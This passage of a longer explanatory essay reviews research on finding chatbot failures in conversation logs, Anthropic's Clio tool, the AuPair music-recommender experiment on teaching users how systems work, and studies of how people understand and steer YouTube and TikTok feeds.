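Those two figures nearly account for the headline result of 79%. If every failure in a one-turn conversation counts as invisible, half of those in longer conversations do, and failures occur at the same rate in both, the overall share would be 59% plus half of 41%, or about 80%. So the 79% mostly reflects how many people sent a single message. The 50% is more informative, because those users wrote again and still gave no sign of a problem.

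It is also unclear how many of the 62,557 labelled failures were real, because the researchers had no human-labelled conversations to check the models against. In one case, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for leading the first meeting of a group of colleagues. ChatGPT wrote generic directions that ran over the limit. The labelling model counted this as a failure, largely because ChatGPT had not asked about the group's grade, subject or purpose. The teacher may have agreed, or may have found the directions a useful draft to edit.

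Instead of a human standard, the researchers measured how often two models agreed in the second stage. They used a score called kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result depended on what the models read:

| What the two models read | Agreement on whether and how a conversation failed | Agreement on whether it was a walkaway |
|---|---|---|
| The report of tags only | 0.84 | 0.81 |
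| The conversation only | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The models agreed most often when they read the same report of tags, which already contained much of the answer. If a tag wrongly indicated that the AI had missed the point, both models would probably repeat the error. When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed about walkaways only 49% of the time, so the evidence on this most common type of invisible failure is weak.

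The tags vary in quality too. In the first stage, the models were fairly consistent in tagging whether the user had corrected the AI (kappa 0.70). They were much less consistent in tagging whether the AI had made a silent assumption (kappa 0.20), which is the kind of fault that users miss.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. According to the podcast network TWiT, Potts's company, Bigspin AI, looks for such failures by analysing users' conversations. A high rate of hidden failure would make that service look more valuable. But the researchers have published their code and data, so others can relabel the conversations using different definitions. For now, the study gives good reason to think that complaints miss many failures, but its percentages are rough.

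### How a company can study its logs without reading them

The people in WildChat agreed to have their conversations published, but most chatbot users have not. Those other users' conversations may contain medical details or business secrets, and there are far too many for staff to read. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without showing the conversations to its analysts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*.

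Suppose Ana asks Claude to improve a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. Clio first has an AI model briefly describe the conversation without private information, for example as "help writing a complaint to a landlord". Clio can also record other features, such as the language and the number of turns. Each feature is called a facet.

Next, Clio turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, which may be in the thousands. The method places *k* centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Ana's letter might end up with other housing complaints, even if they share few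 words with hers.

Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Another model removes any group whose summary still reveals something private. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, and an analyst can explore them on a map. The analyst might see that thousands of people wanted help with housing complaints, but would not see Ana's letter.

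Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them under the right broad topic, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. Real conversations are probably messier than invented ones. When staff checked Clio's descriptions of 100 randomly chosen real conversations, 93 of the descriptions were accurate, and most of the errors involved long conversations covering several topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

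In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. But this protection relies on AI models following instructions, and the researchers could not give a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later outside study, examines ways to extract private information from summaries like these.

Anthropic also makes an exception for safety work, switching off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group to particular accounts and read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. This is how the company found a network of accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation had broken the rules, so checking each one separately would have missed the network.

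Clio can also reveal mistakes that nobody has reported. For each group of conversations, Anthropic compared the share that its automatic safety filters had flagged with a separate model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. Where the two disagreed, staff looked for a fault in the filters. The filters often flagged people who wanted advice on job applications, perhaps because a CV contains a lot of personal information. They also flagged harmless discussions of how much damage a Dungeons & Dragons character could do.

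### From topics to success rates

In 2025 Anthropic used Clio mainly to count what people did with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes the first of a series of reports. That report was based on about a million conversations from seven days, and 37.2% of requests concerned computing and mathematical work, mostly software engineering.

In January 2026 Anthropic added five measures to the analysis in its reports, including task complexity and whether Claude succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude succeeded less often on more complex tasks, and the company roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

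A report in March found that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newer users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the difference remained after Anthropic allowed for the task, the model and the user's country. Experience may well help, but people who get poor results early may also stop using Claude, which would make long-standing users look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

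WildChat and Clio also share a more basic limit. Logs record what people typed, but usually not the consequences. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine and the user leaves, the log looks the same whether the user took that dose, checked the packet or asked a pharmacist. It also can't show whether someone who wrote "thanks" later discovered the error. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't track what happens outside a conversation, and that it is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

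Surveying users can fill part of the gap. Anthropic (2026) began a survey in April because it could not see Claude's effects outside people's sessions, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude use. The survey's subjects include how much of their work people think AI can do and what they expect to happen to their jobs. It leaves out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period studied, which would exclude many people who tried Claude, got a bad answer and gave up. Users also cannot report an error they still believe. To detect those errors, researchers need to run trials in which they give people a problem with a known answer and record what those people decide to do.

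## AuPair: teaching listeners how a music recommender works

Researchers can find out what people believe about a system, which logs can't show, by asking them questions with known answers and scoring the replies. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) did this in *Tell Me More?* with AuPair, an internet radio service they built for the experiment. AuPair was a recommender system, software that chooses items such as songs for a person using data about that person and others. The researchers taught half of their listeners how it worked, then looked at whether the lesson lasted and whether it helped people get the music they wanted.

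### How AuPair chose songs

A listener started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. Its library held more than 36,000 songs from the researchers' own music collections. AuPair measured similarity by the words people use to describe an artist's music, which it got from The Echo Nest, a music-data company that Spotify later bought (WBUR, 2014).

The company's co-founder, Whitman (2012), explains in *How music recommendation works -- and doesn't work* that its software scanned over 10 million music-related web pages a day, picked out the terms people used about each artist, and weighted each term. To find similar artists, it looked for those whose weighted terms matched most closely.

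In their lesson, Kulesza and colleagues explained the weights with a standard formula, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Stanford NLP's *Tf-idf weighting* defines it as the product of tf, the number of times a term occurs in a text, and idf, which is higher for terms that occur in fewer texts. Idf is usually the logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain the term.

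Suppose a library has 1,000 artists, and that people describe 500 of them as "rock", 100 as "punk" and 10 as "Merseybeat", a style from 1960s Liverpool. With logarithms to base 10, the idf is about 0.3 for "rock", 1 for "punk" and 2 for "Merseybeat". Three invented bands might then have these weights:

| | "rock" | "punk" | "Merseybeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Band A** | 20 uses × 0.3 = 6 | 0 | 5 uses × 2 = 10 |
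| **Band B** | 20 uses × 0.3 = 6 | 5 uses × 1 = 5 | 0 |
| **Band C** | 5 uses × 0.3 = 1.5 | 0 | 6 uses × 2 = 12 |

If the software compared raw counts, band A would be closer to band B (a straight-line distance of 7.1) than to band C (15.0). With the weights, band A is 11.2 from band B and 4.9 from band C. A station that starts from band A would therefore play band C, the other Merseybeat band, before band B, even though bands A and B are both mostly described as rock.

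Listeners could steer a station by rating a song out of five or telling AuPair that the song was too mellow. They could also ask AuPair to prefer or avoid a term such as "garage rock", which changed the weight of that term in the search, or rule out whole categories, such as songs from the 1980s. A listener who knew about the weights had an advantage, because a rare word like "Merseybeat" steers a station more precisely than a broad one like "oldies".

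### The lesson and the test

The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one knew any computer science. All of them had a 15-minute lesson on using AuPair, covering tasks such as creating a station and restarting playback. The researchers randomly chose 30 of them for a second 15-minute lesson on how AuPair worked internally. This lesson covered tf-idf, the sources of the descriptive terms (music charts and Facebook pages, for example) and how software measures features of a recording. The first lesson was meant to teach a functional mental model (how to use the system), and the second to add a structural one (how it works).

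Everyone then used AuPair as they liked until a final session on the fifth day. The researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations.

To measure each person's mental model, the researchers gave participants six multiple-choice questions after the lesson and again on the fifth day. For each question, participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. They also said how many of the options they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The researchers scored each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied this by the confidence rating, and added the six results to get a total between −24 and +24.

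For example, someone with four right answers at confidence 4, one right answer at confidence 1 and one wrong answer at confidence 3 would score 16 + 1 − 3 = 14. Mistakes lose more points when they are made with more confidence. A person who guessed every answer would score −3 on average at the lowest confidence and −12 at the highest, so a score of zero is better than guessing.

One weakness of the test as a measure of general understanding is that its questions covered the same kinds of action as the extra lesson. The researchers had planned that lesson by going through each action a listener could take and explaining how AuPair would respond. A high score therefore shows that a person absorbed the lesson, but not necessarily that they could predict what AuPair would do in a situation the lesson left out.

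### What listeners learned from the lesson and from use

The taught group scored higher than the untaught group on the first day (p = .004) and on the fifth (p < .001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lesson had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05. The gap was almost as large when the researchers ignored confidence and counted only right and wrong answers.

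Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. People who had not learned at the start how AuPair worked did not pick it up by using it. This is not very surprising, because AuPair never showed its reasons for choosing a song, and the researchers did not tell participants which questions they had got wrong. Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with a study of gesture-recognition software, in which people did learn the main points of how the system worked through repeated use.

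The untaught listeners nevertheless became more confident in their own account of AuPair. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale, while the taught group's fell from 5.6 to 5.3. The gap between the groups was significant on the first day and had disappeared by the fifth, but the researchers did not report a separate test of the untaught group's rise. A researcher who only asked people how well they understood AuPair would have concluded on the fifth day that the lesson made no difference.

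Studies of commercial services suggest something similar. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, concludes that people can be familiar with a technology without understanding its logic. For *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues interviewed 40 people who used recommenders for an average of almost five hours a day. They describe these people's understanding as sophisticated but did not score it against how the systems actually worked.

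### Did understanding make listeners more satisfied?

The experiment is best known for a different claim. In the paper's abstract, Kulesza and colleagues write that people whose mental models improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction". Their own results give this only weak support:

| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation explained (R²) |
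|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the taught and untaught groups | .129 | – |
| Satisfaction and understanding on day 5 | .272 | 2% |
| Satisfaction and improvement in understanding | .053 | 6% |
| Feeling that the effort of adjusting AuPair was worthwhile, and improvement in understanding | .041 | 7% |

The lesson did not detectably make people more satisfied with their playlists, and neither did a good understanding of AuPair at the end. The claim of a benefit rests on how much a person's understanding score changed between the first and fifth days. That change narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of satisfaction. It did significantly predict whether people found the effort worthwhile, but explained only 7% of the differences between them.

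These results come from nine tests, and running more tests raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about .006. Only one result meets that threshold. People who found the effort worthwhile were also more satisfied (a correlation, or r, of .73), but this links two opinions and does not measure understanding.

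Improvement is also a noisy measure, because a person's score rises by 8 points if they answer just one question confidently wrong on the first day and confidently right on the fifth. The average hardly moved, so some listeners' gains must have roughly cancelled others' losses, and lucky guesses probably account for part of both.

Later writers have tended to drop these qualifications. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, reports that listeners whose understanding increased were more satisfied. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) goes further and cites the experiment as evidence that people with better mental models had more control over the system. In the 2012 data, the quality of a person's mental model predicted neither satisfaction nor the feeling that the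 effort was worthwhile.

### Which way does causation run?

Kulesza and colleagues think that better understanding helped listeners adjust AuPair more efficiently. Consistent with this, listeners whose understanding improved more tended to spend less time on AuPair (r = −.27). But that time included listening to music as well as using the controls, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of efficiency.

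The researchers considered and rejected the possibility that the effect ran the other way, with people learning about AuPair by adjusting it. Among taught listeners, those who used the controls more also improved more (r = .39), but untaught listeners showed no such link (r = .01). They argue that both groups should have shown the link if using the controls were enough to teach people.

This argument is weaker than it looks. With about 30 people in each group, two correlations would differ by this much about 13% of the time by chance. The taught listeners may also have been the only ones who knew enough to learn from changing the settings, in which case using the controls would have improved their understanding but not the other group's.

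AuPair had songs by about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on the radio service Pandora, and one participant praised the system but complained that the selection was poor. Someone whose favourite music was in the library would probably have enjoyed AuPair more, and might also have taken more interest in how it worked.

The comparison between the taught and untaught groups avoids most of these problems because the researchers chose at random who got the lesson. The lesson raised understanding without detectably raising satisfaction, though a study of 62 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The paper doesn't give the two groups' average satisfaction, but if the sign of the test result follows the same convention as the paper's other comparisons, the untaught group was slightly more satisfied.

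The lesson may also have made listeners more confident about using unfamiliar software. Between the first and fifth days, confidence rose for 22 of the 30 taught listeners and 16 of the 32 untaught ones. Kulesza and colleagues report a significant result (p = .011), but they compared the taught group with an even split instead of with the untaught group. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06. The lesson didn't seem to burden people, since both groups reported similar levels of mental effort and frustration.

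### Sound explanations and complete explanations

In the AuPair experiment, a person taught the lesson, which no music service could afford to provide for every customer. In their 2013 follow-up, Kulesza and colleagues studied what written explanations should include. They borrowed two terms from logic. Soundness is how accurate an explanation is ("nothing but the truth"), and replacing a complicated rule with a simpler one reduces it. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"), and leaving out part of the process reduces it.

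They built a new recommender that worked in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the software searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste. It then picked 20 more artists those people listened to. In the second stage, 100 decision trees voted on whether the participant would like each of these artists' 25 most popular songs, 500 in all. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about features such as a song's tempo and loudness. The software recommended the eight songs with the highest certainty.

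Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the software had chosen it. The researchers split them at random into four groups:

| Group | How the choice of song was explained | How much of the system was covered |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness (4 people) | The real method, with examples from the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the software's certainty and an overview of the whole process |
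| Medium soundness, medium completeness (5 people) | One tree that approximated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness (4 people) | The real method, with examples from the 100 trees | Five similar listeners |
| Low soundness, high completeness (4 people) | A single feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, the certainty and the overview |

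This time the researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. The group with the fullest and most accurate explanations had three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best because they would give people enough information without overwhelming them.

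Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups correctly named an average of 5.5 features that the software used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They wrongly named an average of 4.6 features that it didn't use, compared with 6.3. They also found the explanations more worth the effort of reading. The high-soundness, low-completeness group, which got accurate detail without the wider picture, had some of the worst scores. People who saw the real method expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others.

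Some of the additions didn't help. Only two participants mentioned the certainty figures, once each. All 17 assumed at some point that the software used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. One participant read the sheet several times and then asked whether the software took lyrics into account.

The oversimplified explanations reduced trust because people noticed something was wrong with them. One participant, told again that loudness was the reason for a choice, couldn't understand why the software kept using it and ignored features such as energy. The suspicion was correct, since the real method combined several features. But people in this group also doubted that their explanations were complete, although they had received every part. After noticing one implausible claim, they seem to have stopped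 believing the rest of the explanation.

The three lowest trust scores all came from this group of four. If trust had nothing to do with the type of explanation, the three lowest scores would be in the same group only about 3% of the time. But the study was tiny, and Kulesza and colleagues present it as qualitative research. The scores measured trust in the explanations, and people can distrust an explanation and still like the songs. Participants who understood the system better were slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

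Longer explanations can also make a model harder for people to predict. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites an experiment in which this happened with a model that estimated house prices.

### Later experiments on explaining recommendations

For their 2015 paper, Kulesza and colleagues built explanations into a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. The program showed which words had led to each decision and let users add, remove or adjust them. Of the 77 participants, 40 used this version, and the other 37 used a version they could correct only by moving messages to the right folder.

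After half an hour, people with the explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made decisions. Their programs also sorted messages more accurately, averaging 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the group without explanations. But when the researchers later let the programs use every word in the messages instead of a short list, the programs from the group without explanations did better, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.87. That group had sorted almost four times as many messages, which gave their programs more to learn from.

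The study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra controls, because the same people received both. The explanation group could also see a chart of important words during the test, while the others could not. Their higher score may therefore come partly from looking things up on the chart rather than from what they had learned.

A larger experiment found no benefit from explanations. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025) tested 271 people on software that picks a restaurant for a group of friends. They published their hypotheses and study design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which one the software recommended. Some got no explanation, some got a one-sentence explanation, and some got the sentence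 and a chart.

The software chose a restaurant by one of three rules: the highest total rating, the most ratings above 3, or the highest minimum rating. After six practice examples, participants answered six questions. Two asked them to predict a recommendation, two asked what would change a recommendation, and two asked whether a recommendation was correct.

On average, people got 72% of the answers right, and the explanations made no significant difference to their scores (p = .23) or to how well they thought they understood the software (p = .10). Questions about what would change a recommendation were the hardest, with 52 to 54% right in every group. People rated their own understanding lower after the test than before it, perhaps because the questions exposed gaps they hadn't noticed.

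This result doesn't necessarily contradict the AuPair experiment. Everyone in the restaurant study could see all the ratings and several past choices, so they could work out the rule themselves, but AuPair's listeners couldn't see the weights behind its choices. The restaurant explanations were also much shorter than a 15-minute lesson, and one was imprecise. It said that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, which is not quite the same as saying that no other restaurant had a higher lowest rating.

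Some earlier researchers had not checked whether explanations helped at all. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) compared explanations of single recommendations with explanations of the whole system, using software that suggests research papers. Every participant saw explanations because the researchers considered their value well established. According to Waterschoot and Tintarev, the study found that explaining the whole system worked better for spotting wrong recommendations, while the two kinds together were better for showing people how to improve the results.

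Many studies measure what people think of an explanation instead of what they learn from it. The recent experiments described in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) mostly measured reactions such as trust and satisfaction. Such reactions can be a poor guide to how well an explanation works. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), people rated as most effective the explanations that compared a new item with ones they already knew, but explanations based on the item's content or the user's situation were more effective on an objective measure.

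The same explanation can also affect people differently. In *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 Spotify users make one playlist with explanations and one without. The explanations were charts that compared each song with the user's chosen settings for features such as tempo and energy. People who don't usually enjoy effortful thinking were more confident in the playlist they made with explanations. Those who enjoy it most were more confident without them, and several said the reasons were already obvious. One complained instead that the charts had made it clear that the unwanted songs were the algorithm's fault and not the user's.

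## Social media and video feeds: what users believe about them and whether the beliefs are right

Half of AuPair's listeners had a lesson from people who knew how the software worked. Users of Facebook, YouTube and TikTok get no such lesson, although recommender systems choose much of what they see and the companies keep the details secret. Users come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. These are informal beliefs, true or false, about how a system works and why.

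Much of this research goes back to two studies of Facebook's News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know that software chose which of their friends' posts they saw. When posts were missing, people often assumed that their friends had decided to exclude them. In a follow-up, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) identified ten folk theories about the feed, including that Facebook shows you more posts from the friends you interact with most and that posts with many likes and comments reach more people.

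### How folk theories form

Users often form a folk theory after something in their feed surprises them. One user of Chinese video apps watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and then found the feed full of material about AI. A user who sees this might reasonably conclude that one or two views are enough to change a feed. Users also pick up theories from other people. People who make videos for a living swap theories about what gets a video recommended, which researchers call "algorithmic gossip".

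Mozilla's study *'Nothing changed'* describes YouTube users who experimented, trying one action after another to see what would change their recommendations. The effect of an action is hard to judge because a feed changes even when the user does nothing new. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the TikTok histories of 100 people who had downloaded and donated their own records. It used software to sort the videos into 100 categories by content and found that, on average, about four of the five categories a person spent the most time on were different the next day. A user who presses a button on Monday and sees a different feed on Tuesday may credit the button with a change that would have happened anyway.

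### How people try to train a feed

In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people in late 2022 and early 2023 about how they influence their feeds. Most used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), an app for sharing pictures and short videos.

Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback from implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of preference, such as pressing "Not interested", and 21 of the 34 interviewees had done that. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the software uses to infer a preference, such as watching a video to the end. But many interviewees used ordinary behaviour as a deliberate signal. Twenty ignored or swiped past posts to discourage similar ones, 19 ran searches to attract new material, and 14 clicked on posts partly to get more like them. Four lingered on a post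 for the same reason. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, which one of them described as letting the system "cool down".

Some users had thought about how their feedback might affect what strangers saw. One woman swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she believed that if enough people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it.

The results were mixed. A fan of the volleyball cartoon *Haikyuu!!* had searched for it so often that its merchandise filled her feed. When she moved on to another series and searched for that instead, the old recommendations kept coming. Another woman searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Three people switched off personalisation, but all of them turned it back on because their feeds became much less interesting.

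This behaviour changes the data the recommender learns from. Someone who skips a video they would have enjoyed, hoping to get more variety, sends the same signal as someone who dislikes it. If the software counts the skip as dislike, it learns something false about that person's tastes.

A recommender may also learn something false about other people. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. Some users know this and try to exploit it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns ask supporters to like and share work by groups whose posts they believe the platform suppresses.

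Fedorova and colleagues' mathematical model suggests how such a campaign could succeed. In an invented example, eight readers each give a bestseller a score of 1 and ignore a poetry book, while two readers do the opposite. The recommender looks for shared patterns of taste, each with a strength called its singular value. Here that is the square root of the number of readers who share the pattern, so it is 2.83 for the bestseller and 1.41 for the poetry. If the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than 1.5, it discards the poetry readers' tastes and recommends the bestseller to them by default.

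Suppose three of the bestseller's fans also give the poetry book 0.9. The weaker pattern rises to 1.73, so the software keeps it and recommends poetry to the two readers who want it. The three fans still get the bestseller because they scored it higher. If they had exaggerated further and given the poetry more than 1, the software would have recommended poetry to them too.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using records from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations improved for readers of niche books, with little loss of accuracy overall. But in the simulation, 80% of the people who mainly read the most popular books took part, far more than a real campaign could expect.

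### Do YouTube's feedback buttons work?

YouTube tells users that they can manage their recommendations with its feedback buttons. Mozilla tested this claim between December 2021 and June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension assigned each volunteer at random to one of six groups, five of which got a "Stop recommending" button on YouTube videos. In four of those groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, the control group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button, so that Mozilla could see whether an easy button led people to give more feedback.

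This design avoids the main problem with trial and error, because if people's interests drift or YouTube changes its recommendations for everyone, the control group should change too. The button also looked the same to everyone who had it, so expectations about a particular signal could not explain differences between the groups.

Volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Mozilla paired each rejected video with videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation "bad" if it resembled the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 of the about 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest.

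Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates of bad recommendations, and Gizmodo the reductions compared with the control group:

| What pressing the button did | Rate of bad recommendations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 39% | – |
| Sent a dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Sent "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Removed the video from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Sent "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

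Every signal prevented some bad recommendations, but even the most effective one prevented fewer than half. The differences between the groups are more informative than the rates themselves, because for most of the study the assistants judged pairs selected to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. The share of bad pairs in such a sample doesn't measure how much of a typical YouTube feed is unwanted.

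YouTube objected to Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said that the report ignored how YouTube's systems worked, and that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to calling the buttons broken, since a person may reject a cooking video because the presenter is annoying and still want other cooking videos. Mozilla acknowledges that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some of the later recommendations.

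But the objection supports Mozilla's other complaint, that YouTube doesn't make clear what the buttons do. A user who presses "Not interested" on a war video may think they have asked YouTube to stop recommending videos about war, while YouTube treats it as a much narrower request. Mozilla suggested that YouTube explain, for example, that "Don't recommend channel" reduces recommendations from that channel but similar channels may still appear.

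Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people about their attempts to control their recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% saw no change, 23% had mixed results and 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped. One participant got rid of medical videos, but they returned in large numbers a month later.

People who believed that a button did nothing were wrong on average, but the effect was too small for anyone to notice reliably in their own feed. An 11% reduction means that someone who would have seen nine unwanted videos sees eight. Measuring that difference took an experiment with thousands of people.

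### What TikTok does after a like, a skip or a complaint

Many TikTok users believe that if they like a video, similar ones will follow almost immediately. Masood and colleagues checked the donated histories for this effect. They used an AI model to turn each video's pictures and sound into an embedding, as Clio does with descriptions of conversations, and measured the distance between embeddings to judge how similar the videos were. For example, two videos about gaming were 28 units apart, and each was more than 57 units from a video of a concert.

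The ten videos shown after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten shown before it. If the belief were right, they would have been closer. For videos that people had shared, the gap was 5.3 units. With 100 videos on each side instead of ten, the gap was only about half a unit or less.

The donated histories are good evidence against an instant, visible response to a like, but likes could still affect the feed. People may be most inclined to like a video during a run of similar ones, and such runs end sooner or later anyway. A like could slow that change, and the next videos would still be less similar to the liked one on average. Finding out would have required comparing people who liked a video with otherwise identical people who didn't. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of about 5 to 11, so it may have picked the next few before the user pressed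 the button, and the like could affect later ones.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, made the missing comparison for skipping and the "Not interested" button. They ran automated TikTok accounts on simulated Android phones. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of its recommendations, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

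The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages that the app had sent to TikTok. This gave them several accounts with the same history, which they could make behave differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

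The researchers repeated the comparison between skipping videos and marking them "Not interested" 15 times, on the topics of cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better in 10 of the runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five. But it is harder to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

The effect of skipping videos or choosing "Not interested" did not always last. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had skipped a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. For accounts that had used "Not interested", this happened in 5 of 15 runs. Arguably, a recommender should respond to what a person now watches, and a user who has become interested in cooking again would be pleased. But someone trying to give up gambling might want the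 earlier request to count for more.

"Not interested" seems far more effective on TikTok than on YouTube, but this may be partly because the two experiments tested very different behaviour. The TikTok accounts rejected every video they were shown on the topic, whereas the YouTube volunteers who used Mozilla's button rejected about five videos each, perhaps often on different subjects. The studies also took place years apart and defined unwanted videos differently. Still, the comparison fits a theory about Xiaohongshu from one of Li and colleagues' interviewees, who thought the app makes small adjustments, so the user has to keep complaining to have much effect.

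Real people are less persistent than an automated account, and they also like, share, comment and follow. Kaplan and colleagues therefore accept that "Not interested" could have a measurable effect and still disappoint users who expect it to remove a topic completely.

Platforms have since added topic controls. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders that adjust how often broad subjects such as sport and travel appear. That December, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which lists the interests it has inferred for a user and lets them ask for more or less of each. These controls are closer to what many people seem to expect from "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues used their accounts only to watch, skip and complain, so their results don't show whether the sliders work.

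A platform's own explanations may not correct users' theories either. TikTok gives a reason for each recommendation, but Masood and colleagues report that an earlier audit using automated accounts found many of these reasons made no sense.

### When can people predict a complex algorithm?

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that simplicity is the wrong goal for feeds, though some people take all this confusion as a reason to go back to simple ones, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first. Most people could predict how a language model would sort posts into political and non-political ones without knowing what any of its billions of calculations were.

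They propose that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions, and only then:

| Condition | Meaning | A ranking that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind | Posts with the highest share of commas in their punctuation |
| Compact | The algorithm follows one idea, or several that people think of as one | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
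| Aligned | People and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Most likes, with random errors added to the counts |

The researchers tested this on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each person saw a feed ranked by one of these algorithms, without an explanation of the ranking. They then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Finally, they made more predictions without being told the results. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

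People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others. They were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest of the five algorithms that met all three, and 61.6% on the easiest of the others. Meeting only one or two of the conditions gave no significant benefit. The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People did well with a toxicity ranking that used a complex AI model, but badly with a ranking that just counted words such as "I" and "me".

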